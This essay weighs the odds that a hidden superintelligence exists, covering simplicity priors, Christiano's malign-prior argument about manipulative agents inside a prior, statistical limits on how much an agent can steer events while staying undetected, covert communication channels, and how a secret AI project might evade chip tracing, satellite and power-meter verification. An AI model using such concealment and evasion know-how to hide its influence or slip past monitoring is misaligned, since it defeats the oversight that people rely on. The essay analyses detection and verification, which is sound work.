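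This objection applies differently to each kind of hidden agent. A machine built on Earth is quite like the teapot, because it needs makers and materials, and we know a fair amount about how people obtain and use both. An agent from elsewhere is less like the teapot, because we know that one planet has produced a species that builds machines, and we know of no law that prevents another species from going much further. Our background knowledge is nearly useless for judging whether a simulated universe has a maker, since everything we know about how things get made comes from inside the universe it supposedly made.

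Garvey (2010) argues in *Absence of evidence, evidence of absence and the atheist's teapot* that people who disagree about the teapot can agree about everything else in the world, whereas a theist and an atheist cannot. The atheist is committed to a different account of why the universe exists and is the way it is, even if that account is that there is no reason. The Secular Frontier's *Brian Garvey on Absence of Evidence, Evidence of Absence* (2011) also reports his complaint that the analogy relies on assumptions about prior plausibility.

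A silent, inactive probe that has drifted beyond Neptune for a million years is a teapot in Garvey's sense, because believers and sceptics would disagree only about the probe. The maker of a simulation is closer to Garvey's God, because the hypothesis offers an explanation of why there is a world. An agent that secretly steers human history falls between the two. A sceptic needs another explanation for each event the agent is supposed to have caused, but historians can usually provide one.

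Being a rival explanation is not enough to give a hypothesis equal odds. It gains support only if it makes what we observe more probable than its rivals do. "Someone made this world" is compatible with almost any world, so it predicts very little about ours.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen raises a more general objection. He thinks the teapot argument is a fine piece of rhetoric, but that its logical form is unclear and attempts to clarify it show that it is far from cogent. According to a reader's comment on the blog exapologist (2012), his critique depends on the teapot, unlike God, having a prior probability of essentially zero. We rightly reject the teapot even though we can't disprove it, but it doesn't follow that we should reject another hypothesis we can't disprove, unless that hypothesis shares whatever made the teapot improbable.

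This applies fully to a hidden superintelligence. Comparing it to Russell's teapot is a good reply to someone who thinks the lack of disproof counts in its favour, but calling it improbable requires reasons specific to superintelligences.

### Simplicity as a source of priors

One possible basis for a starting probability is the number of details in a claim. Bury's donkeys seem absurd partly because so many details have to be true. There have to be animals on a planet of Sirius, and they have to be donkeys, speak English and take an interest in eugenics.

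In 1921 the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued that simpler scientific laws deserve higher prior probabilities. Any finite set of measurements fits infinitely many laws. If we plot the height of a thrown ball at ten moments, a smooth parabola may pass through all ten points, but so do infinitely many curves that wiggle between them. All these curves fit the points equally well, yet scientists confidently expect the next measurement to fall on the parabola. Wrinch and Jeffreys thought this confidence must come from the prior.

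Infinitely many hypotheses also can't all be equally probable, because their probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity instead of 1. But we can rank them from simplest to most complex and give them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to exactly 1. The probabilities must eventually shrink toward zero in any assignment that adds up to 1. That alone doesn't prove that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, because someone could give a few complicated ones the highest probabilities.

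In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, made the idea precise by treating each hypothesis as a computer program that prints out the observations. The description length of the program is its size L in bits, and its weight is 2⁻ᴸ. A string of observations x gets the total weight of all the programs that print it:

P(x) = the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over every program that prints x

Each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains how these weights produce predictions. To predict what follows 0101, we compare the total weight of the programs whose output starts with 01010 to the total weight of those whose output starts with 01011. The ratio gives the odds that the next bit is 0 rather than 1.

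Description length depends on the language. Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which a programmer must type each character of a command ten times. Some programs that are short in Python become long in this version, though the programmer can avoid much of the extra length with a command that runs ordinary Python. In general, description lengths in two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the size of a translator between them. Enough data outweighs this difference. When a hypothesis has no data in its favour, the difference remains, so the choice of language matters most in the cases where people would like the prior to settle the question.

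Solomonoff's prior is also uncomputable. No program can work out its exact values, so nobody can calculate the description length of a hidden superintelligence. In practice, the prior supports only a modest rule, that each added detail lowers a hypothesis's probability unless the rest of the hypothesis already makes that detail likely.

### Multiplying out the details

This lesson doesn't require Solomonoff's theory. The probability that several claims are all true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second if the first is true, and so on. The purely illustrative figures below show how that might work for an agent that originated elsewhere.

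| Claim | Probability, given the claims above it | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| A superior agent exists somewhere in our galaxy | 1/2 | 50% |
| One is in our solar system | 1/1,000 | 0.05% |
| It knows of us | 9/10 | 0.045% |
| It wants to stay hidden | 1/10 | 0.0045% |
| It has never slipped | 1/2 | about 0.002%, or 1 in 44,000 |

Someone could think the first claim is as likely as not and still give the last line a probability of 1 in 44,000. People who argue for a hidden agent often defend only the claims at the top of such a table, then talk as if they had defended the last line too.

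The result depends heavily on the figure for the solar system, which is the least certain. If there is a single agent and it could be at any of the galaxy's hundred billion or so stars, that figure should be about one in a hundred billion, and the result becomes about 1 in 4.4 trillion. If such agents spread until they occupy a tenth of all stars, the figure should be one in ten, and the result becomes about 1 in 444. We have not observed any other civilisations, so we can't tell which figure is closer.

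Multiplying like this can also make a hypothesis look too improbable, by counting the same thing twice. An agent that had reached our solar system would very probably notice us, so the table lowers the probability only slightly for the requirement that it knows about us. Someone might instead multiply by the chance that a random agent knows about humans, perhaps one in a thousand, but that would count the difficulty of getting here again. The table's last line, the chance that the agent has never revealed itself by mistake, is also the chance that our observations so far would have missed it. Anyone who includes it should not also lower the odds for those observations.

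The table covers only one way for a superintelligence to be here. A machine built on Earth would not have to travel, so it needs its own table, and the results for separate routes should be added. However uncertain the figures are, each line can be no more probable than the line above it.

### Is a powerful mind simple?

A critic might object that counting details is unfair to hypotheses about minds, because "There is a mind that can do anything" takes only a few words, while a full description of the weather takes many volumes.

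The philosopher Richard Swinburne defends a view of this kind about God. He argues that theism is a very simple hypothesis because it proposes one person with unlimited power, knowledge and freedom, which leaves no limits to explain. If a being could lift at most a million tonnes, for example, we would want to know why it could not lift more. But the biologist Richard Dawkins argues in *The God Delusion* (2006) that a God who could design the universe and attend to every creature in it would have to be at least as complex as the things he is supposed to explain, and so at least as improbable.

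Swinburne's argument does little to support the idea of a hidden superintelligence, whatever its merits for God. A superintelligence in the sense used here is much more capable than humans but still limited, so we can ask why each limit falls where it does. Dawkins's argument also only partly applies, because its target is a complex mind that nothing produced, whereas an alien mind or a machine would have a history. Evolution produced human brains from much simpler beginnings, and it could have produced something cleverer elsewhere.

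On LessWrong, one reader objected that hypotheses about an agent creating our universe explain complexity with greater complexity, without enough evidence to justify it. Another replied that the idea of a simulated world follows from what current theory predicts about the future, and compared us to Adam and Eve alone on an island. They might assume that they sprang from the ocean, but once Eve has had a child who grows to resemble them, they can reasonably infer that they had parents too. In the same way, the second reader suggested, a civilisation that is about to create simulated worlds has some reason to suspect that it lives in one.

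Much of this disagreement arises because description length measures the rules and starting conditions, not the things they produce. In Conway's Game of Life, a standard example, cells on a grid switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on, and these few rules generate intricate patterns. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* reports programs for the Game of Life of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes might be enough for the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a way of reading the results, though he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for universes of this sort. The part about intelligent life is speculation, but it shows how a complicated mind could have a short description.

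A hypothesis therefore loses a lot of starting probability if it has to specify a mind piece by piece, but almost none if the laws of nature would produce that mind anyway. This means the penalty is fairly small for claiming that physics as we know it has produced a superior agent somewhere. The penalty is larger for claiming that the agent is nearby and hiding, because the laws don't imply either.

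Adam and Eve had more evidence than we do, because they had seen a birth and nobody has seen a simulated world come to contain people like us. Attempts to get around this lack of evidence by counting simulated observers raise separate problems.

### Agents inside the prior

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that, because minds can have short descriptions, Solomonoff's prior might give a lot of weight to hypotheses containing agents who want to manipulate anyone who uses the prior.

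The argument begins with a short program that simulates a universe. Solomonoff's prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so the program's enormous running time doesn't count against it. Intelligent beings evolve in the simulated universe and discover that their physics is very simple. They realise that someone elsewhere, using Solomonoff's method to make predictions, would give weight to the program that simulates them. They study which civilisations might use the method, and arrange part of their own universe so that, read out in the right way, it matches those civilisations' observations. Because this output predicts well, the program gains weight. At an important moment, the beings change the output to influence a decision.

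In a comment on *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, Christiano retells this as a story about our own descendants, who spend a billion billion years on the project and never learn whether it worked. The post's author objects that the beings cannot know which features of their world the program prints. With 80 output instructions and three equally likely settings for each, there are 3⁸⁰ possibilities and no evidence to choose between them. Christiano answers that the beings could try many channels at once and ignore the ones they cannot control. He adds that a program printing the readings of a particular camera on Earth also needs a complicated rule for finding that camera.

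Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) address this worry in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, where they propose Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals. It would weigh theories partly by their length. If some of those theories contained hidden agents, the system might not be as harmless as it looked. They think an agent would have difficulty hiding this way. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would cut a theory's prior by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate agent would probably need many more. The agent's planning would also use computation needed for accurate predictions, so the theory would fit the data less well. They describe this as a double penalty, and say that the threat needs more research.

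The ten-bit argument is convincing against a theory with an added agent, but weaker against Christiano's version, in which nobody adds the agent. Xu had already considered the objection that malign programs must be more complicated than honest ones, and replied that the beings' strategy follows from the simple universe they evolved in, so it adds no length to the program. The argument about computation is stronger against these beings, because simulating a universe takes an enormous amount of computation and a system with limited computing power could hardly do it. But that argument applies to the system that Bengio and colleagues propose, not to Solomonoff's prior, which ignores running time.

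Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) lists what else the argument requires. The manipulators' universe must be simple and must evolve intelligent life fairly quickly. Its inhabitants must have enormous computing power and care a great deal about influencing other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rival manipulators. Wyeth used to think the argument was wrong, but now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw. Solomonoff's method doesn't include the assumption that a computer inside the world is running it, so it would assign a low probability to its actual situation and might give too much weight to exotic explanations. Wyeth still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

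This argument shows that we can't assume a preference for simplicity will always count against hidden agents. It isn't evidence that such beings exist, because it only concerns what one formal method would give serious weight to, and if Wyeth is right, the method could do so because of a defect.

### Never zero

The statistician Dennis Lindley warned against giving a probability of exactly zero to anything that is logically possible. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. No evidence can raise a probability of zero, so someone who gave hidden superintelligences that probability to avoid the difficulties above would remain unconvinced even if one revealed itself publicly.

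A universal prior satisfies Cromwell's rule automatically. *Universal prior* (Yudkowsky, 2016) defines it as a prior that gives positive probability to every thinkable hypothesis, for some reasonable meaning of that phrase. But one chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is also positive, and raising it to roughly even odds would take a thousand bits of evidence. Cromwell's rule forbids zero but doesn't specify how far above zero to start, so "you can't rule it out" is no reason to move from one in a billion to one in a hundred.

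### A reserve for what nobody has thought of

A careful reasoner should also keep some probability for hypotheses that no one has proposed. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, including ones that later scientists accepted. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

The orbit of Mercury is a good example. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory could explain, and proposed an unseen planet or group of small bodies as the cause. People called the supposed planet Vulcan and looked for it for decades. In 1915 Einstein explained the shift with general relativity, a theory that nobody in 1859 had imagined. An astronomer of 1859 would have been right to think that something unknown might be going on, but wrong to give all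 of that probability to Vulcan.

People make the same mistake when they argue that the universe is full of things we don't understand, so a superintelligence may well be hiding in it. Suppose someone reserves 10% for explanations that no one has thought of. People have thought of a hidden superintelligence, so it falls outside that reserve and needs its own probability. Even if a new hypothesis draws its probability from the reserve when someone first proposes it, it should take only its own share. If the reserve covers a million mutually exclusive possibilities, the average share is one in ten million. To give a named candidate much more than that, we need a reason to favour it over the others. Without one, we are privileging the hypothesis, which means singling it out merely because someone mentioned it.

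Surprising evidence doesn't automatically favour a hidden superintelligence either. If astronomers saw something that no current theory could explain, it would be reasonable to put more probability on the reserve. But a hidden superintelligence would gain on the other unknown explanations only if it made that observation more likely than they did, on average.

### When no single number seems right

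A person may still feel that no exact prior is justified. Schwarz (2008) thinks that, within limits, many different priors are equally rational, and wonders whether he thinks so because he has no determinate set of priors himself. Some philosophers make this kind of uncertainty explicit with imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's opinion by a range of priors.

Someone might say, for example, that the probability of a hidden superintelligence is between one in a hundred and one in ten million, and then apply Bayes' rule to every prior in that range. Seven bits of evidence that one exists would raise the top of the range to about 56% and the bottom to about one in 78,000. This person would have learned something, but might still be unable to say whether a hidden superintelligence was more likely than not to exist.

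Someone who tries to be modest by allowing every starting probability between zero and one can never learn from evidence. For any finite amount of evidence, some of these probabilities are so close to zero that they stay negligible after updating, and others are so close to one that they stay close to one, so the range doesn't change. To learn from evidence, a person has to exclude some starting probabilities as too extreme, and the reasons for excluding them have to come from background knowledge and from how much detail the hypothesis contains.

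## Can an agent be powerful and leave no trace?

The earlier examples assumed that a concealed agent had a low probability of being detected. Whether a very powerful agent could have such a low probability depends partly on what it does with its power. Someone who knows the password to your bank account has power over your savings even if they never log in, but your statements won't change unless they move money.

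An idle superintelligence could be invisible to anyone looking for its effects, though a search might still find the agent itself. But most people who wonder about a hidden superintelligence imagine one that is doing something, such as steering history or looking after us. Such an agent would make some outcomes more frequent than they would otherwise be, and observers could count those outcomes.

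### Steering towards improbable outcomes

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a way to measure this steering, which he calls optimisation. Rank all the possible outcomes by how much the agent would like them, then find the probability that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have happened without the agent. The smaller that probability, the more optimisation has taken place:

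optimisation power in bits = log₂(1 / probability of doing at least this well without the agent)

For example, if an agent gets its second choice out of eight equally likely outcomes, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is 2/8, which corresponds to two bits.

Yudkowsky treats a highly optimised outcome as strong evidence that something optimised it. A commenter objected that he considers only one of the two hypotheses. Suppose we know that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits of optimisation. A ten-bit outcome is then evidence *against* an optimiser, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter is right, because a likelihood ratio compares the outcome's probability under each hypothesis. A politician's run of mildly good luck is poor evidence that a superintelligence supports her, since a superintelligence that wanted her to win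 could presumably do much better, unless it was holding back to avoid notice.

### How much influence stays hidden

How much holding back would be enough? Let P(x) be the probability of observing x if the agent is present and Q(x) the probability if it is absent. If the agent is present, the evidence that each observation provides is, on average,

D(P‖Q) = the sum of P(x) × log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) over every possible observation x

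Statisticians call this the *relative entropy* of P with respect to Q. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and positive otherwise.

Suppose an agent makes a fair coin land heads 51.9% of the time. Each head is about 0.054 bits of evidence for the agent, and each tail is about 0.056 bits against it. Heads are slightly more common, so each flip favours the agent by about 0.001 bits on average. Someone who starts with odds of a million to one against the agent needs about 20 bits to reach even odds. That takes about 20,000 independent flips on average, though luck could easily move the total evidence up or down by seven or eight bits. If the agent is absent, the same number of flips will provide about 20 bits against it.

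Small biases are much easier to hide than large ones, because the evidence per flip grows with the square of the bias. If the agent doubled its bias, the watcher would need only about 5,000 flips. The next table shows how far an agent could bias the coin while keeping the total expected evidence to one bit.

| Flips watched | Chance of heads | Extra heads in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.9% | about 6 |
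| 10,000 | 50.6% | about 59 |
| 1,000,000 | 50.06% | about 590 |

With a hundred times as many flips, the agent can add only ten times as many extra heads without being detected. The share of events it can secretly change therefore shrinks as people watch for longer.

Engineers find the same pattern when they study how to send a message without revealing that a transmitter is on. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) uses the fact that a cap on relative entropy limits even the best statistical test a watcher could run. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) shows that, for a broad class of channels, the amount of hidden information can grow only with the square root of the number of channel uses.

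They also describe an exception. Suppose a channel produces equal numbers of random 0s and 1s when the transmitter is off. A sender who uses two signals equally often can produce the same mix, so the watcher sees no difference. A receiver who shares a secret key with the sender can still read the message, and the sender can transmit as fast as if nobody were watching.

A hidden agent could exploit the same loophole. Imagine a lottery with ten million tickets in which an agent chooses every winner from a private list. If the people on the list look like a random sample of ticket holders, the relative entropy is zero for anyone who sees only the results, even though the agent controls every draw. But someone who had found the list beforehand would gain about 23 bits of evidence from a single draw that matched it, enough to turn odds of a million to one against into about ten to one in favour.

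A relative entropy of zero therefore means that the agent does not affect what a particular observer can see, though it might still have a large effect on the world. An agent that rigs lotteries presumably does so for a reason, and if the winners all start funding the same cause, someone who tracks their spending will detect the agent.

### What the test needs

The calculation for the coin was easy because we knew how the coin would behave without the agent and which way the agent wanted it to land. For a hidden superintelligence, we don't know how the world would behave without it or what it wants.

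The person looking for the agent could try to infer its goals from what happens. Yudkowsky asks how you could tell that a random-looking string of 30 coin flips wasn't exactly what some mind wanted. If a mind did want that string and could produce it, the flips would be about a billion times more probable than by chance, which is 30 bits of evidence. But there are about a billion strings it could have wanted, and with no reason to favour this one, singling it out lowers the prior probability by 30 bits, which cancels the evidence. If the next 30 flips repeat the string, however, they provide another 30 bits of evidence without lowering the prior any further. Yudkowsky compares this to running a business. The evidence must first cover the assumption that there is a mind, and the work of finding out what it wants and how powerful it is, and only what is left over counts as profit.

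The baseline is even harder to find. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several attempts to improve on Yudkowsky's measure and assumes a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing. A commenter replied that finding this distribution "is the entire problem". For example, getting a taco takes little optimisation in Berkeley and a great deal in a desert, but to measure how much, we need to know how likely a taco is to turn up in each place if the agent does nothing.

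We can't check human history for a superintelligence's influence the way a casino checks a suspicious roulette wheel against other wheels, because we have no second history known to be free of superintelligences. If an agent has been interfering for as long as people have kept records, its influence is already in the figures we would use as a baseline. A mistaken baseline can also produce apparent evidence of an agent when there is none. Over 20,000 flips, a slightly bent coin that lands heads 51.9% of the time would provide those same 20 bits of evidence for the agent, because the calculation compared the agent only with a perfectly fair coin.

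### An AI designed to leave no trace

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, approach concealment from the opposite direction. They want to make powerful AI safer by giving it a goal that penalises it for changing the world. The AI would maximise

U = u − μR

where u is its task, such as making paperclips, R measures its impact, and μ sets how much impact matters compared with the task. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. To make that a real possibility, they imagine that the starting signal has to pass through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it.

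One proposal is to define low impact as undetectability. Suppose we have a partial description of a nineteenth-century Londoner of whom no record remains. If nothing we know today helps us tell whether this person existed, they probably had very little impact. Similarly, under this definition, an AI would have no impact if the state of the world some time later, perhaps 50 years, was equally likely whether or not the AI had been switched on.

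Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that an AI could always meet this standard. Their definition uses an idealised reasoner with unlimited computing power. If that reasoner could see everything about the world at that later time, it might always detect the AI, however little the AI did. They therefore suggest measuring how much of the data the reasoner would need before that data was ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. The reasoner would need only a small sample to detect an AI that had reorganised the world, but might need nearly all the data to detect one that had barely acted.

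Concealment is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the observer. Humans see a tiny part of the world and can't calculate most of its consequences, so an agent could hide from us even if it couldn't hide from an ideal observer. Relative entropy also depends on what the observer can see. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that it becomes infinite if we compare complete descriptions of the worlds with and without the AI, because those descriptions include whether the starting signal got through, which is enough to tell the two worlds apart.

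An undetectable action can still have a large impact, though. In another of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice, who wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this as high impact, since many minor things could have swung such a close vote. But an agent that could predict the voter's response might serve apricots in order to elect Alice, and historians would see only an ordinary breakfast.

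In Yudkowsky's more extreme example, a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. In principle, forcing the switch into the right position could give off as little waste heat as a single photon. We can therefore infer little about how much an act mattered from the size of its physical trace. The hard part for the agent is finding enough such switches and knowing which way to set them.

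### Influence that never varies

An agent might also go unnoticed because its influence is the same everywhere and at all times. *Living in the shadow of superintelligence* uses this idea to suggest that the laws of physics might be goals that a superintelligence has already achieved.

Yudkowsky's post, though not written in reply, contains a good answer. Saying that a coin always wants to come up heads predicts the same results as saying that it always comes up heads, but requires more assumptions. Talking about goals becomes useful when we can predict where something will end up better than we can predict how it will get there. If a commuter's usual road is blocked, we may not know which way she will go, but we can still expect her to reach the office. Physical laws give us no similar reason to talk about goals, because we can't block a law to see whether the same result comes about by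 another route, and the laws already let us calculate many of the steps in between.

Markets do better on this test. If frost ruins one country's coffee crop, we can expect higher prices to draw coffee from elsewhere, even if we don't know which farmers will supply it. But the aims of farmers and buyers can explain this without another mind that wants people to have coffee. Some people call markets superintelligent because they coordinate far more knowledge than any trader has. Markets do produce more than the same people could without trading, but outperforming disorganised humans is a much lower standard than outperforming humans at nearly every cognitive task.

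### Corporations as agents

Corporations have a stronger claim to be agents. Kuipers (2012) argues in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* that they are intelligent agents already sharing our world. They have goals, make plans and use resources to carry them out. Some of their knowledge is in documents and databases, but most is in the minds and skills of their members. A large corporation is also distinct from even its most powerful member. Apple, for example, fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Corporations can outlive everyone in them, and the largest negotiate with sovereign states as peers.

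Kuipers doesn't claim that corporations are superior to us in every way. He thinks that they are probably not conscious and that they have far less imagination than individual humans. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to an essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, accepts that corporations and future superintelligences are both non-human optimisers. But evolution is one too, so being a non-human optimiser doesn't make something a superintelligence.

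Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives the most detailed objections. Corporations are strongly superhuman at work they can divide among many people, so Boeing can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could. They do much worse when a task has to go through one mind. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have chosen its best Go player, but it probably would not have played far above that person's level, so it would have lost to the world champion. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against "the World". Corporations also think no faster than their members, and outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* reports a related objection from Muehlhauser, whom its author consulted, that organisations are less versatile than human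 beings.

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* concludes that they are superintelligent only in a limited sense. That seems right, and the limits are easy to find because corporations are visible. We can compare what they achieve with what their members could do alone, but we have no such baseline for an agent that might be behind all of history.

### Would we recognise superior ability?

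Even with a good baseline, people might not recognise what they were looking at. In *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines landing on an alien planet and finding a gleaming machine with superconducting cables and dozens of perfectly meshed gears. We might conclude that something had designed it even if we had no idea what it was for. Yudkowsky explains that many different goals lead to the same smaller problems, such as making parts that last and transmitting force, and we can recognise a good solution to one of these without knowing the final goal. But this only works if the agent's goals have some order. If they were as random as the snow on an untuned television, its actions would look random too.

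Several commenters thought this came close to William Paley's argument that living things must have a designer, as a watch must have a watchmaker. One pointed out that natural selection, an unintelligent process, has already produced gears and electrical conductors on Earth. Another compared mud with salt. A pile of mud would take an enormous amount of information to describe exactly, but ordinary processes make mud all the time. A salt crystal shaped like a perfect dodecahedron is much simpler to describe but far more suspicious, because salt naturally forms cubes.

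Recognising an intelligence greater than ours also depends on whether we can check its work. Someone who could never find the prime factors of a very large number can still check them by multiplying them together. A weak chess player can't follow a champion's reasoning but can see who won, and we can rank two programs that both beat every human by having them play each other. Advice on how to govern a country for the next two centuries is much harder to check. We might reject good advice because we failed to understand it, or accept bad advice because it was persuasive.

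The same difficulty arises with machines in plain view. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports claims that AI may already have passed the point beyond which humans can't predict its progress. Musk cited AI systems that had solved open mathematical problems and hacked into outside computers. Mathematicians can check a proof, but a break-in is harder to interpret. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed the hacking on poor security by the companies involved. If he is right, the break-ins are weak evidence of the systems' skill. The neuroscientist Anil Seth similarly called the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a person that it is human, "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence".

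## Could an AI built on Earth be running unnoticed?

Of all the hidden agents that people have proposed, a machine built on Earth is the one we know most about. Its makers would need chips, electricity, buildings and staff, and all of these leave records. The probability that such a machine exists and has gone unnoticed is the product of two others:

P(built and unnoticed) = P(built) × P(unnoticed | built)

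P(built) has changed since the LessWrong thread about living in the shadow of superintelligence. Anyone who suggested then that a superintelligence was already running on Earth had to assume an invention that nobody could describe. Companies now have a method that has repeatedly produced more capable AI. They train a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, on enormous amounts of data. Because they find out what it can do only by testing it afterwards, a system could be more capable than its makers realise.

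This version of the hypothesis therefore has a known mechanism, though nobody knows whether that mechanism can produce a superintelligence. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, from September 2026, describes superintelligence as not yet achieved. It reports one group's estimate that superintelligence could arrive within one to ten years, and the view of Darrell West of the Brookings Institution that AI will take years, if not decades, to match the full range of human skills.

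It's easy to multiply the two probabilities incorrectly, because both depend on the size of the project. Suppose a huge project has a 1% chance of having succeeded and a 1% chance of staying hidden if it did. The chance of both is 1 in 10,000. A tiny project might have a 50% chance of staying hidden but only a 1 in 10,000 chance of having succeeded, so its chance of both is 1 in 20,000. Combining the huge project's chance of success with the tiny project's chance of staying hidden gives 1 in 200, which is too high for either project.

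A superintelligence could have gone unnoticed because its makers are keeping it secret, because it is running somewhere outside their control, or because they have misjudged what it can do.

### What a secret project would need

The usual unit of AI computing power is Nvidia's H100, a chip designed for AI work. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which announced a public database of large AI sites, the leading data centres had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in mid-2024. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, a site belonging to Elon Musk's xAI, to have the equivalent of 1.4 million in 2026.

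In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that at the smaller of those figures, the chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts. The rest of the servers and the network would bring the total to about 150 megawatts, roughly what 150,000 American homes use. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, the cluster would cost between $6 billion and $7 billion.

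A government or a very rich company could afford that, but it would have trouble hiding the result. Epoch AI's analysts search satellite images for chillers and cooling towers, which usually stand outside the buildings. They estimate a site's power from the size and number of these machines, then check the estimate against permits and company statements. The sites they track take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt of capacity after construction starts, so satellites have plenty of time to photograph the work. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, will cover more land than 450 football pitches, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

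Satellite images show much less about what happens indoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that it may be unclear who owns the chips and who uses the data centre, and that a few cooling methods leave no obvious sign outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may not reliably distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. Infrared images might help, since a busy data centre tends to stay at a steady temperature all day, but a secret project may be best hidden in a data centre that is already publicly known.

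Coverage is also incomplete. When Epoch AI's database opened in November 2025, its 13 American sites held about 15% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that many data centres under 100 megawatts could together provide significant computing power. By Teague and colleagues' figures, a single 100-megawatt site could run about 65,000 H100 chips.

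Investigators can also look for a hidden AI by tracing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is fairly loose, because a million H100s would be a cluster on the scale of Colossus 2. But someone would have to generate and deliver about 1.5 gigawatts of electricity to run them. According to the paper, hiding even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, though nobody can rule it out.

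A state could try harder than a company to hide an AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even classified government programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. It also points out that public satellite images show the power lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much electricity as a large AI data centre.

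Teague and colleagues consider putting the data centre on the seabed. Cold water would solve the cooling problem, and satellites would be unlikely to detect the heat unless the water was shallow and calm. But repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and engineers often have to fix such faults by hand. A state would also need pressure vessels from a few known shipyards, and cable-laying ships, of which the world has about 60. Teague and colleagues conclude that an underground site or one disguised as ordinary industry is a more likely hiding place.

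Most of these detection methods come from proposals for checking that countries comply with future AI treaties. *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) argues that such checking is feasible because so few organisations control the necessary computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, including security features inside the chips, devices attached to them, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. Satellite images only supplement these layers. Nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies, so the chance of catching a secret project is lower today than it would be under the proposed system.

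*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) gives a detection probability for one such check. Training makes a data centre's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm, and the study tested whether a meter for the whole facility could detect this despite eight ways of disguising it. The best disguise escaped detection in 13% of runs over a day of observation, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A day without an alarm therefore multiplies the odds of training by about 0.13, which is nearly three bits of evidence against it. The operator can avoid detection by varying the work drastically, but in small-scale experiments this required 93–267% more computing to train the model equally well.

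However, the meter detects a regular schedule, so other machinery with a similar cycle can set it off. It would also miss a superintelligence that had finished training. Running a trained system usually takes much less hardware than training it, so an AI might be easier to hide after training than during it.

All these searches assume that a superintelligence needs a lot of hardware. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so no law of nature requires intelligence to use as much power as a city. Someone who discovered a vastly more efficient method could use it in an ordinary office building, which satellite analysts would have no reason to examine. But they would have had to find it before companies with far more researchers and chips, which lowers P(built).

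### How far ahead could a company be?

A company can also keep a system to itself for a while without hiding a building. Delaney and Acharya argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) that corporate laboratories increasingly hold AI systems considerably more capable than any the public can use. Their example is an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad but would not be released for months. OpenAI also finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023.

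The best AI in the world is therefore probably somewhat better than the best AI you can use, but that is well short of a hidden superintelligence. If public systems improve steadily, one that a company has held back for seven months should be about seven months ahead of them. A hidden superintelligence would require either a much longer lead or a sudden jump in ability. The mathematics model also wasn't a secret, since outsiders knew about its result long before they could use the model.

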